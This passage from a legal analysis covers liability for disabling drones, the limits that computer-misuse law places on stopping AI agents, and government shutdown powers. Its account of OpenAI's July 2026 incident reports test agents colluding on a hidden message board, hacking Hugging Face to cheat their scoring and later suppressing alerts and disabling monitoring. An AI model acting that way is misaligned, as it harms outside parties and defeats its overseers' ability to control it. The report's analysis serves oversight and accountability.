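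The fire would have destroyed the house anyway. The owners could not recover even for the goods they had been carrying out, because waiting for them to finish might have made the demolition useless. But the court said that anyone who tore down a building without actual or apparent necessity would have to pay.

A drone that is already falling has little value left, but a working drone that the police shoot down may be worth its full price. *Surocco* is therefore a weaker reason to deny payment for the working drone.

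The Californian judges hoped that the legislature would arrange compensation. New York already had a compensation statute when a fire destroyed hundreds of buildings there in 1835. The statute let the mayor order the demolition of hazardous buildings and provided for paying their owners, according to *American Print Works v. Lawrence* by Gillman, Graber and Whittington.

### When the police destroy property

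The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". American courts disagree about whether this rule covers property that the police destroy in an emergency. Most of the cases involve buildings.

In June 2015 an armed suspect hid in the Lech family's house in Greenwood Village, Colorado. After a 19-hour standoff, in which the police used explosives and an armoured vehicle, the house was uninhabitable. Rebuilding cost about $400,000, and the city offered $5,000, according to The Washington Times (2019). In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), the Tenth Circuit held that damage done under the state's power to protect public safety, called the "police power", is not a taking. The decision is not binding precedent, but the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin follows a similar rule.

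In July 2020, police in Texas wrecked Vicki Baker's house while ending a siege in which a fugitive held a 15-year-old girl hostage. *Baker v. City of McKinney* (Higginson, 2023) rejected her federal claim because the damage had been necessary to protect people in an emergency. She then relied on the Texas Constitution, which covers property that the government damages or destroys as well as property it takes. On 22 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of $59,656.59 in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026).

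In *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), police had destroyed a house where escaped convicts were hiding. The Texas Supreme Court held that "innocent third parties are entitled by the Constitution to compensation for their property", but it did not criticise the police for destroying the house.

The US Supreme Court has declined to settle the federal question, refusing on 19 October 2026 to hear two more cases. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes both. Carlos Pena lost about $60,000 when Los Angeles police fired tear gas into his print shop, where a fugitive had barricaded himself. Police did at least $16,000 of damage to Amy Hadley's house in Indiana because they had wrongly linked a fugitive to her internet address. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it remained an open question whether the lower courts' approaches were correct.

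Federal appeals courts differ more in their reasoning than in their results. *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Feldstein Soto, Mills and colleagues, 2026), filed for Los Angeles, argued that every federal appeals court to consider the issue had refused compensation for reasonable police action. State constitutions look more promising for owners. In September 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court held that using the police power does not automatically exempt the state from paying, according to the blog post *SWAT takings*. In that case, police aircraft on a drug operation flew so low over a legal hemp farm that the wind from their rotors and propellers did an estimated $37,000 of damage, Capitol Beat reported.

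None of these buildings or crops was dangerous. A drone diving at a crowd is more like the diseased cedar trees in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), which Virginia could destroy without paying for them, so its owner should expect no compensation from the government. If the drone lands on a car, the car's owner is in much the same position as Baker or the hemp farmer and has a stronger claim than the drone's owner, particularly under a state constitution.

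It is harder to decide who pays when the machine is a hijacked drone, because the drone is dangerous but its owner may be blameless. The Bond Case Briefs summary of *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025) notes that a "hostile force" outside the city's control had seized the print shop. A city could argue that a hijacked drone had also been seized by a hostile force outside its control.

### Claims against the officer

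An owner can also try suing the officer personally. For claims under the federal Constitution, American officers have "qualified immunity", which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. State laws provide their own immunities. When an officer does lose, the employer usually pays.

Immunity does not always protect an officer who makes a careless mistake. In 2017 an FBI team broke into the wrong house in Atlanta and pointed guns at a couple inside. The team leader blamed his personal GPS device. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not face trial but the agent could, because a jury might find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the error (Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court says Atlanta family cannot take the government to trial*). A raid on a home is far more intrusive than bringing down a drone, but an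 officer who skips the required check of whether a drone has permission to be there might not be immune either.

English courts can also make someone pay for acting carelessly, even when the decision to act was justified. In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), police fired a gas canister into a gun shop to drive out a dangerous intruder, and the shop burned down. Necessity justified using the canister, but the police had to pay because they fired it without firefighting equipment to hand.

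### Keeping the drone

The owner of a disabled drone may not get the wreckage back. If federal agents seize a drone under their counter-drone powers, it is "subject to forfeiture", meaning that the government can seek to keep it permanently. If a state or local agency seizes the drone, that agency's state law governs the process, according to Mondaq's *SAFER SKIES Act gives states power to block drone risks*.

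The FBI said that it and its partners seized more than 600 drones near World Cup games. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, says that these seizures raise questions of fairness and that forfeiture laws encourage police corruption. Many states let agencies keep at least part of the property they take through forfeiture, so an officer's department may profit from a doubtful seizure.

Owners can contest a forfeiture, and federal law generally protects those who did not know about the misuse, but the Constitution does not guarantee that protection. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of a car because her husband had used it to commit a crime, and the state owed her nothing. A company whose drone was hijacked could also lose it without compensation in a state with weak protection for innocent owners. The company should ask for the drone back quickly, partly because its records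 may show who took it over.

### Mistakes and side effects

American and English civil courts excuse reasonable mistakes about danger, so when someone disables a harmless robot in the reasonable belief that it is dangerous, the owner bears the cost. If a defect made the robot behave alarmingly, the owner may be able to blame the maker. But American tort law generally does not let buyers claim for damage to the defective product itself, so the owner would have to rely on the warranty or sales contract.

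German law is fairer to owners when police make mistakes. State police laws generally compensate people who were not responsible for a danger. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has extended this to owners whose property only seemed dangerous, provided the false impression was not their fault. Robot companies therefore have a good reason to make harmless machines look harmless, since they may otherwise lose compensation.

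If debris from a dangerous drone accidentally injures a bystander, the person who knocked the drone down is generally not liable unless they were careless, for example by firing a rifle towards a playground. The bystander may have a better claim against whoever made the drone dangerous, such as an operator who flew it recklessly at a crowd and should have expected someone to knock it down.

England's Civil Aviation Act 1982 goes further and makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground even without proof of negligence. The owner can recover the money from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as a person who shot the aircraft down without justification. The Act probably covers drones. If a defect caused the danger, the injured person may also be able to claim from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products that reach the market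 after 9 December 2026, because it expressly covers software.

Suppose the drone was carrying a defibrillator to a man whose heart had stopped, and he died because it never arrived. His family could sue the person who shot it down, but they would have to show that a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, which is much easier if the drone had a hospital's name on its side. They would probably lose if the shooter reasonably believed the drone was about to hit a child. They might also have a claim against the ambulance service if it relied on a single drone with no backup, since drones fail for many reasons besides gunfire.

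Disabling a machine can erase the records of what it was doing. In a civil case, the person who broke the machine normally has to prove that doing so was justified, so rescuers who destroy a robot's memory may damage their own defence. The owner of a hijacked machine may lose the only evidence that identifies the hijacker, and with it any chance of being repaid.

American courts can penalise people who destroy evidence they had a duty to keep, sometimes by letting the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt their case. That penalty would be harsh on someone who broke a robot to free a pedestrian, but appropriate for a company that wiped its own copy of the robot's data a week later.

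### A $20,000 drone and a $5,000 car

Suppose someone in the United States brings down a $20,000 drone, and it lands on a parked $5,000 car. Both are beyond repair, so the total loss is $25,000. The table shows who probably bears each part before any insurance pays out.

| What happened | Drone ($20,000) | Car ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander stops a drone that its owner is flying recklessly at her | Drone's owner | Drone's owner |
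| A bystander stops a drone that dives because of a hidden defect | Drone's owner, who may have a warranty claim | The maker |
| A neighbour shoots a harmless drone that he thinks is spying | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| A certified officer stops a drone that its owner is flying recklessly at a crowd | Drone's owner | Drone's owner; if nobody can find them, the city or the car's owner |
| A certified officer stops a harmless drone by mistake | Usually the drone's owner | The city or the car's owner |

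The threatened bystander pays nothing in either case, provided she was not careless. But if she deliberately knocks the drone into the car to save herself, she could have to pay the $5,000 under O'Brien's reasoning. She could then try to recover it from the reckless owner.

The neighbour owes the full $25,000, and his insurer will probably refuse to cover at least the drone, because he meant to destroy it. Froomkin and Colangelo, who would allow more force against drones that seem to be spying, might make the drone's owner bear the $20,000 loss if the neighbour's fear was reasonable. The neighbour would also have a defence to the claim for the drone if he reasonably thought that it was about to hit his child. The car's owner would then have to show that the shot was careless, which should not be difficult in a residential street.

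The officer is unlikely to pay anything personally. If the drone's owner has vanished, the car owner's insurance may exclude damage by the government, as Reason notes is common. The car's owner can then seek compensation from the city. In Texas they would have a good claim for the $5,000 under the state constitution, but in Colorado they would bear the loss under the reasoning in *Lech*.

If a court follows *Lech*, the federal claim of the harmless drone's owner fails even if the officer was wrong. If it follows *Baker*, the owner could argue that destroying a harmless drone was never objectively necessary. The city would reply that it looked necessary at the time, and courts have not settled which argument is right.

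A city also should not be able to defeat a compensation claim by pointing out that the SAFER SKIES Act sets aside state and local laws that would otherwise forbid an authorised takedown. As *Steele* shows, a government can act lawfully and still have to pay.

### How these rules affect the decision to act

The threatened bystander has little financial reason to hesitate, which is right when somebody may get hurt. A possible $25,000 bill should persuade the neighbour to go indoors or ring the police. The rule in *Vincent* works well when only property is at stake, because it makes people compare what they might save with what they will have to pay. When a life is at stake, the rule is a poor fit because a rescuer may be unable to pay for the stranger's machine they need to disable.

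Officers may not have to pay for the damage, and their city may not either. In that case, the city has little financial reason to buy nets rather than weapons that bring drones down on cars. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), a study by the Institute for Justice, found that governments frequently refuse to compensate owners although they could easily afford to. The Institute is not neutral, since it represents Pena and campaigns for compensation, but the cases above fit its conclusion.

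An officer may have ten seconds to decide, and the risk of making officers too cautious is a good reason not to bill them. Cities may fear that paying the bill themselves would have the same effect, but this is a weak argument against billing the city. A city that pays the car's owner promptly can still pursue a reckless drone owner for the $5,000, and is much better placed to do so than someone who has just lost their car.

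## What private parties and courts may do against an AI agent

An AI agent may run on a server in another country, beyond the physical reach of the people it harms, whereas a passer-by can reach a delivery robot that is pinning someone to a wall. The people harmed usually see only the messages the agent sends them, which they can refuse. To stop the agent itself, they normally have to persuade somebody else to act, because breaking into the computer it runs on is a crime.

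### Who can stop an agent

Suppose a travel agency runs a booking agent that uses a developer's model and works from a server the agency rents from a cloud company. One night the agent starts making and cancelling reservations at a small hotel, hundreds of times an hour. Five parties can intervene.

| Party | What it can stop | Legal basis | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the travel agency) | The agent itself | It owns or controls the agent | Similar agents that others run |
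| Developer | The model's replies, without which the agent can't choose its next step | Contract terms, and control of its own computers | A model that the agency has downloaded |
| Host (the cloud company) | The rented server | Contract terms, and ownership of the hardware | A copy on another company's server |
| Network provider | The agent's traffic | Contract terms and telecoms law | An agent that finds another route |
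| The site (the hotel) | The agent's access to the hotel's own system | Control of that system | Anything the agent does elsewhere |

The hotel has the strongest reason to act but the least power to end the problem. The travel agency can end it immediately, but its staff may be asleep.

Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that a company using somebody else's model can stop only its own use of it. The company can revoke the agent's passwords and take the agent offline, but the developer still controls the model. That would be enough for the hotel unless a fault in the model made every travel agency's agent behave the same way.

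Hosts and network providers rely mostly on their contracts, which usually let them suspend a customer whose server is attacking other people. In the EU, internet providers must generally treat all traffic equally, but they may block some of it to protect the security of their networks or their users' equipment.

Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that ordinary software design already limits rogue agents, arguably better than the law restrains human ones. Agents usually deal with a business through an interface that the business controls and that accepts only certain requests. A hotel's interface could, for example, refuse more than five bookings an hour from one customer. Such limits work well against a clumsy agent, but much less well against one that can find security flaws or use stolen passwords, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

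### No right to enter someone else's computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a command. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains similar offences. Under both laws, the hotel may block the agent on its own system but may not enter the travel agency's server to switch the agent off.

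This is true even if entering would be easy and harmless. Suppose the hotel's technician guesses the server's password, logs in and stops the agent without touching anything else. The agency might well be grateful, but the Computer Misuse Act, unlike the Criminal Damage Act, has no defence of believing that the owner would have agreed. Prosecutors must prove that the technician knew the access was unauthorised, but a technician who only believes the agency would agree if asked knows that it hasn't agreed.

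Congress made the same distinction in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As passed, the Act let companies use "defensive measures" on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent, despite any other law. But it defined the term to exclude measures that break into, disable or substantially harm a system whose owner has not agreed.

Police usually need a warrant to enter a computer running an AI agent. Congress has set the criminal law aside for named officials who stop drones, but neither Congress nor the British Parliament has done so for officials who stop AI agents.

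A threat to life might give someone who disables an agent a defence. If an agent were altering the settings on a hospital's ventilators, and the only way to stop it in time was to log in to the server running it, an English technician could plead duress of circumstances. German law has a general necessity defence that could also apply. An American technician could not be sure of a defence, because the Supreme Court left open in *Oakland Cannabis* whether courts may recognise unwritten defences to federal crimes. But the hospital would usually do better to disconnect the ventilators from the network, which is faster and plainly lawful.

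### Keeping agents off a website

A site can block an agent without proving harm. Suing the agent's owner is harder, and American courts have changed their position on when a site can sue.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared auction prices was sending software to eBay's website about 100,000 times a day. eBay told it to stop and blocked 169 of its internet addresses, but the company switched to others. The visits made up at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California nevertheless banned them as a trespass to chattels, mainly because other companies might do the same and together overload the site.

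California's Supreme Court defined trespass more narrowly in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel engineer had sent six critical emails to thousands of the company's employees, and Intel had only partly succeeded in blocking them. The court held by four votes to three that this was not a trespass, because the emails did not damage the computers or slow them down. It accepted that *eBay* was different because the activity in that case threatened to burden eBay's system.

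The court in *Hamidi* did not require Intel to accept the emails. It quoted a comment in the Restatement of Torts that owners may use reasonable force to protect their property even against harmless interference for which they could not sue. This supports letting website owners block agents. A hotel, for example, may block an agent that reads one page of its site without causing harm, although the hotel would probably lose a trespass suit.

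European sites can often rely on contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website could use its terms to restrict automated copying of flight data, even if the data had no intellectual property protection. The site would still have to show that whoever ran the software had agreed to the terms.

The most important case on AI agents so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its access breached the site's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

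On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, at Amazon's request, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's site. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising. The Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

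On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon when the assistant shops there. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), no appeals court had decided this question before, and the ruling is limited to the facts presented. The case has gone back to the lower court, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

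The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, and it may be able to close the accounts of customers who break its terms. The ruling also depends on a customer with a valid account asking for the visit. Nobody asked the OpenAI agents to enter Hugging Face in July, and they used other people's passwords, so the ruling would be little help to OpenAI.

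### Hacking back

Some people think victims should be allowed to do more. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill in 2017 and again in 2019 to legalise some "hacking back", which means breaking into an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or stop the attack. Neither version got out of committee.

The bill would have given victims a defence to criminal charges under the CFAA if they entered an attacker's computer to gather evidence, monitor the attacker or disrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's data or endangering public safety, and the computer's owner could still have sued them. The hotel's technician might therefore have been able to pause the booking agent, but deleting its saved files would have been much riskier.

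The best argument for hacking back is that the police can't respond to most attacks and almost never respond within minutes. The law accepts this argument for robots, since a passer-by doesn't have to wait for a court before tipping one over. An agent is also property, so stopping it does not in itself hurt anyone.

A passer-by can see which robot is crushing a pedestrian and what else is attached to it, but the victim of a computer attack often sees only the last machine in a chain, which may belong to another victim. The July attack passed partly through a computer that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. If Hugging Face had hacked back, it might have hit that customer first, and the chain could just as easily have included a hospital's server.

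A victim may also misjudge who is responsible. Hugging Face initially did not know whose agents had attacked it, and a company in that position could have suspected a foreign government. A private counter-attack on a government's computers might lead to retaliation against people who had no part in the decision. Congress was right not to pass the bill, and should not do so until victims can identify an attacker's computer much more reliably.

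### Disruption with a court's permission

Courts sometimes allow what victims may not do alone. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left back doors on thousands of servers. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April. The FBI dealt with these in several steps:

1. It identified the infected servers and asked a federal judge in Houston for a warrant. Under a 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure, one judge can authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.
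2. It connected to each server, copied the back door as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it.
3. It left everything else alone. It didn't repair the flaws in the email software or look for other malicious programs.
4. It then tried to tell the owners, by email or through their internet providers.

Most of these owners were innocent, and the FBI had not asked for their consent, so the warrant limited what the FBI could do to their machines. The FBI has used the same approach since. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had deleted a Chinese spying program from about 4,200 American computers.

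Private companies can ask courts for civil orders. Microsoft pioneered this against botnets, networks of hacked computers controlled by one operator. In February 2010 it sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that Microsoft said could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. It filed the case secretly in Virginia and asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue without hearing the other side. Microsoft argued that the operators would move the botnet if warned.

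The judge agreed the same day and ordered VeriSign, which manages all internet addresses ending in ".com", to cut off 277 addresses that the operators used to send commands. Microsoft then tried to notify the people who had registered them, mostly in China. Nobody contested the case, and later that year the court gave Microsoft permanent control of almost all the addresses. Microsoft never entered the infected computers, which still had the malicious program on them but could no longer receive commands in the usual way.

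Hearing only one side increases the risk of mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft got a similar order over addresses belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals had been abusing. A technical error cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers, and Microsoft gave the addresses back within days.

Both methods could work against an AI agent that had copied itself onto hacked computers or took its instructions from a fixed address. They are less suited to an agent that breaks into a network on its own initiative, because there may be no person who intended the attack. The FBI needs probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime, and the relevant CFAA offences require a person to act intentionally. Microsoft's main claims also depended on deliberate wrongdoing.

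Investigators who don't yet know where an attack comes from will usually have good reason to suspect a human criminal. Their case for a warrant may weaken once they learn that the attack was an accident. By then they should also know which company's agent it is, and can ask that company to stop it. A civil order would be most useful if the company refused, or if the agent's hosting provider was willing to shut it down but feared that its customer would sue.

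The time it takes to get a warrant or court order is a bigger problem. The FBI got its warrant months after the first back doors appeared, and Microsoft prepared for a long time before it got its order. But the July intrusion into Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend.

### What each party could have stopped in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had turned off some safeguards for the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

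METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who could have intervened comes mostly from OpenAI.

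| Party | What it could lawfully have stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All the agents | At any time, with a clear warning on 27 June |
| Hugging Face | The agents' access to its own systems | As soon as it detected them; it cut them off on 13 July |
| Modal and its customer | The rented computer that the agents were using | From 9 July, if either had noticed |
| Other online services | The accounts that the agents had entered | As soon as they noticed |
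| The FBI | Computers covered by a warrant | After somebody reported the attack and a judge approved |
| A court | OpenAI's tests, by ordering OpenAI to end them | Realistically from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents |

OpenAI developed and deployed the agents and controlled the environment they ran in, so it needed no warrant, contract or emergency to stop its own test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

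On 5 July, OpenAI took an internal server offline after the agents had overloaded it, and found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Restarting the tests looks like the more serious mistake. Stopping one test in June would not have prevented the attack if OpenAI had launched the next one under the same conditions, but keeping the tests off until it understood the June incident probably would have. That would have delayed some research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what happened as a failure to act on several warnings.

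OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may explain the decision, but it would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and an OpenAI team had seen the message board in May.

Hugging Face did what the law allows a victim to do. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and reported the attack to law enforcement. It used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers.

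These steps protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. A victim's right to block an agent does not protect anyone else. On 19 July, six days after losing access to Hugging Face, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face might have been able to stop the agents by sending them a message. METR found that agents used words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to coordinate, and sometimes waited when another agent asked them to. The message board was on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face would have needed permission to post there, but it could lawfully have left a plain notice on its own servers. A message designed to trick an agent into deleting files on somebody else's computer would be much riskier, because the CFAA covers intentionally causing damage by sending information.

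A notice might not have worked anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

A court could have done little in time. On 13 July, Hugging Face could have sued unknown defendants, as Microsoft did, and perhaps obtained an order against Modal's customer or the other services. It could not have named OpenAI as a defendant. By the time the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, OpenAI was already shutting down the tests.

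### OpenAI's shutdown procedures

OpenAI stopped the agents in stages over ten days. On 19 July, its monitoring system raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read hundreds of stored passwords and other secrets and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test on 20 July. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

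OpenAI has since changed its rules. Automated monitors now check the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a sensible default because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas in June it was a reason to carry on. If the rule had applied on 19 July, OpenAI should have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than three hours before the agents took over the machine. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

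OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody answers the alert. Goryachev quotes a 2 September letter to members of Congress in which OpenAI said its goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

All this depends on the alert arriving. In October OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A shutdown system should therefore also halt the agents when the monitoring signal is lost, as some trains brake automatically when the driver stops responding.

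The 30-minute rule is only a company policy, so OpenAI can change it and Hugging Face has no obvious right to enforce it. However, a company that tells the public about a safety procedure and then ignores it could face a claim for deceptive business practices.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a claim of this kind against OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

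California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, outsiders could not have known how often OpenAI needed to stop its agents or whether it stopped them in time.

Bonta's complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. These claims suit an accident because neither requires the state to prove that anybody at OpenAI wanted the agents to hack Hugging Face. Having to prove that would be a serious obstacle under the CFAA.

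The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 for each one. Even if the court counted each of the 700 agents as a separate violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $3.5 million. The orders Bonta wants could matter much more, since they would require OpenAI to end the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. For example, a judge could make the 30-minute rule a legal obligation, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it violated the rule. But the state sued four months after the attack, so the lawsuit can only help prevent future attacks.

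California's Civil Code lets a person who suffers special injury from a public nuisance remove or, if necessary, destroy the thing that causes it, provided they do so peacefully and without unnecessary damage. If OpenAI's agents were a public nuisance, Hugging Face could argue that this law allowed it to enter OpenAI's computers and shut the agents down. The argument would probably fail, because a state privilege can't excuse a violation of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

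## Government orders to shut down an AI system

In July 2026, neither Hugging Face nor a court could have stopped OpenAI's agents in time. A government might stop such a system sooner by ordering its developer to switch it off, because nobody would first have to break into a computer or win a lawsuit. The EU has had this kind of power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The United States improvised one from its export laws in June 2026, and politicians in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for this.

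### What the EU can order

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, including recruitment software. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products.

A national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have, so it covers remote switch-off more clearly than the Machinery Regulation does.

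These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules, so few rules apply to recruitment software before December 2027. Until then, the powers matter mainly for practices that the Act bans outright, such as some kinds of social scoring.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also date from 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and request that the developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

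The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The European Commission could therefore do little about a dangerous model that a company is still testing in its own laboratory. It also can't retrieve every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

The best European example of a shutdown order so far comes from data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made some changes and restored it about four weeks later. The order took effect quickly because OpenAI cooperated and could block access in a single country.

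### Asking a court

A government without a special power to shut down an AI system can ask a court for an injunction, as California is doing in its lawsuit against OpenAI. An American judge can order a company to stop before the trial if the government is likely to win and irreparable harm is likely in the meantime. The judge must also weigh the effect on each side and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. If the company has had no notice, the order normally lasts at most 14 days.

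An injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help the defendant break it. A cloud company that knowingly kept an agent running for its developer could therefore be in contempt of court.

The main obstacle to ordering an AI system shut down is that the government needs a legal claim. No federal statute requires AI developers to be able to stop their systems, so government lawyers have to argue that the developer deceived consumers or created a public nuisance. These arguments take time to prepare, and a judge may reject them.

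American agencies have occasionally made companies destroy AI models. Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo-app company Everalbum had to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Deletion is a suitable remedy when a company has built a model unlawfully, but it would come far too late to stop a model that is attacking somebody, and it would destroy evidence.

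### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model could then identify security flaws and show how to exploit them.

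The department restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

Export law was poorly suited to this danger, because a model that helps people hack is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, including criminals, if it had been able to verify its users' nationality. The order also cut off America's allies. On 16 June, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, cited it as a reason to worry about Britain's reliance on foreign technology, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

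The order would also have been hard to challenge. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company would have to rely on narrower grounds, such as a constitutional claim. A dedicated statute could specify what justifies a shutdown and allow the company to challenge the order in court.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

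The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns of AI systems, acting through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

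An AI system would fall under the bill if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would have to meet three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others, for instance as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

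The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition may leave a large gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of Fable 5 until 2027, when many customers might already have moved to a newer model. A court would probably count the revenue from all of a company's covered systems, because counting each model separately would exempt almost every new one. CISA could also settle the question, since the bill requires it to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

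Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. A company that broke these rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day.

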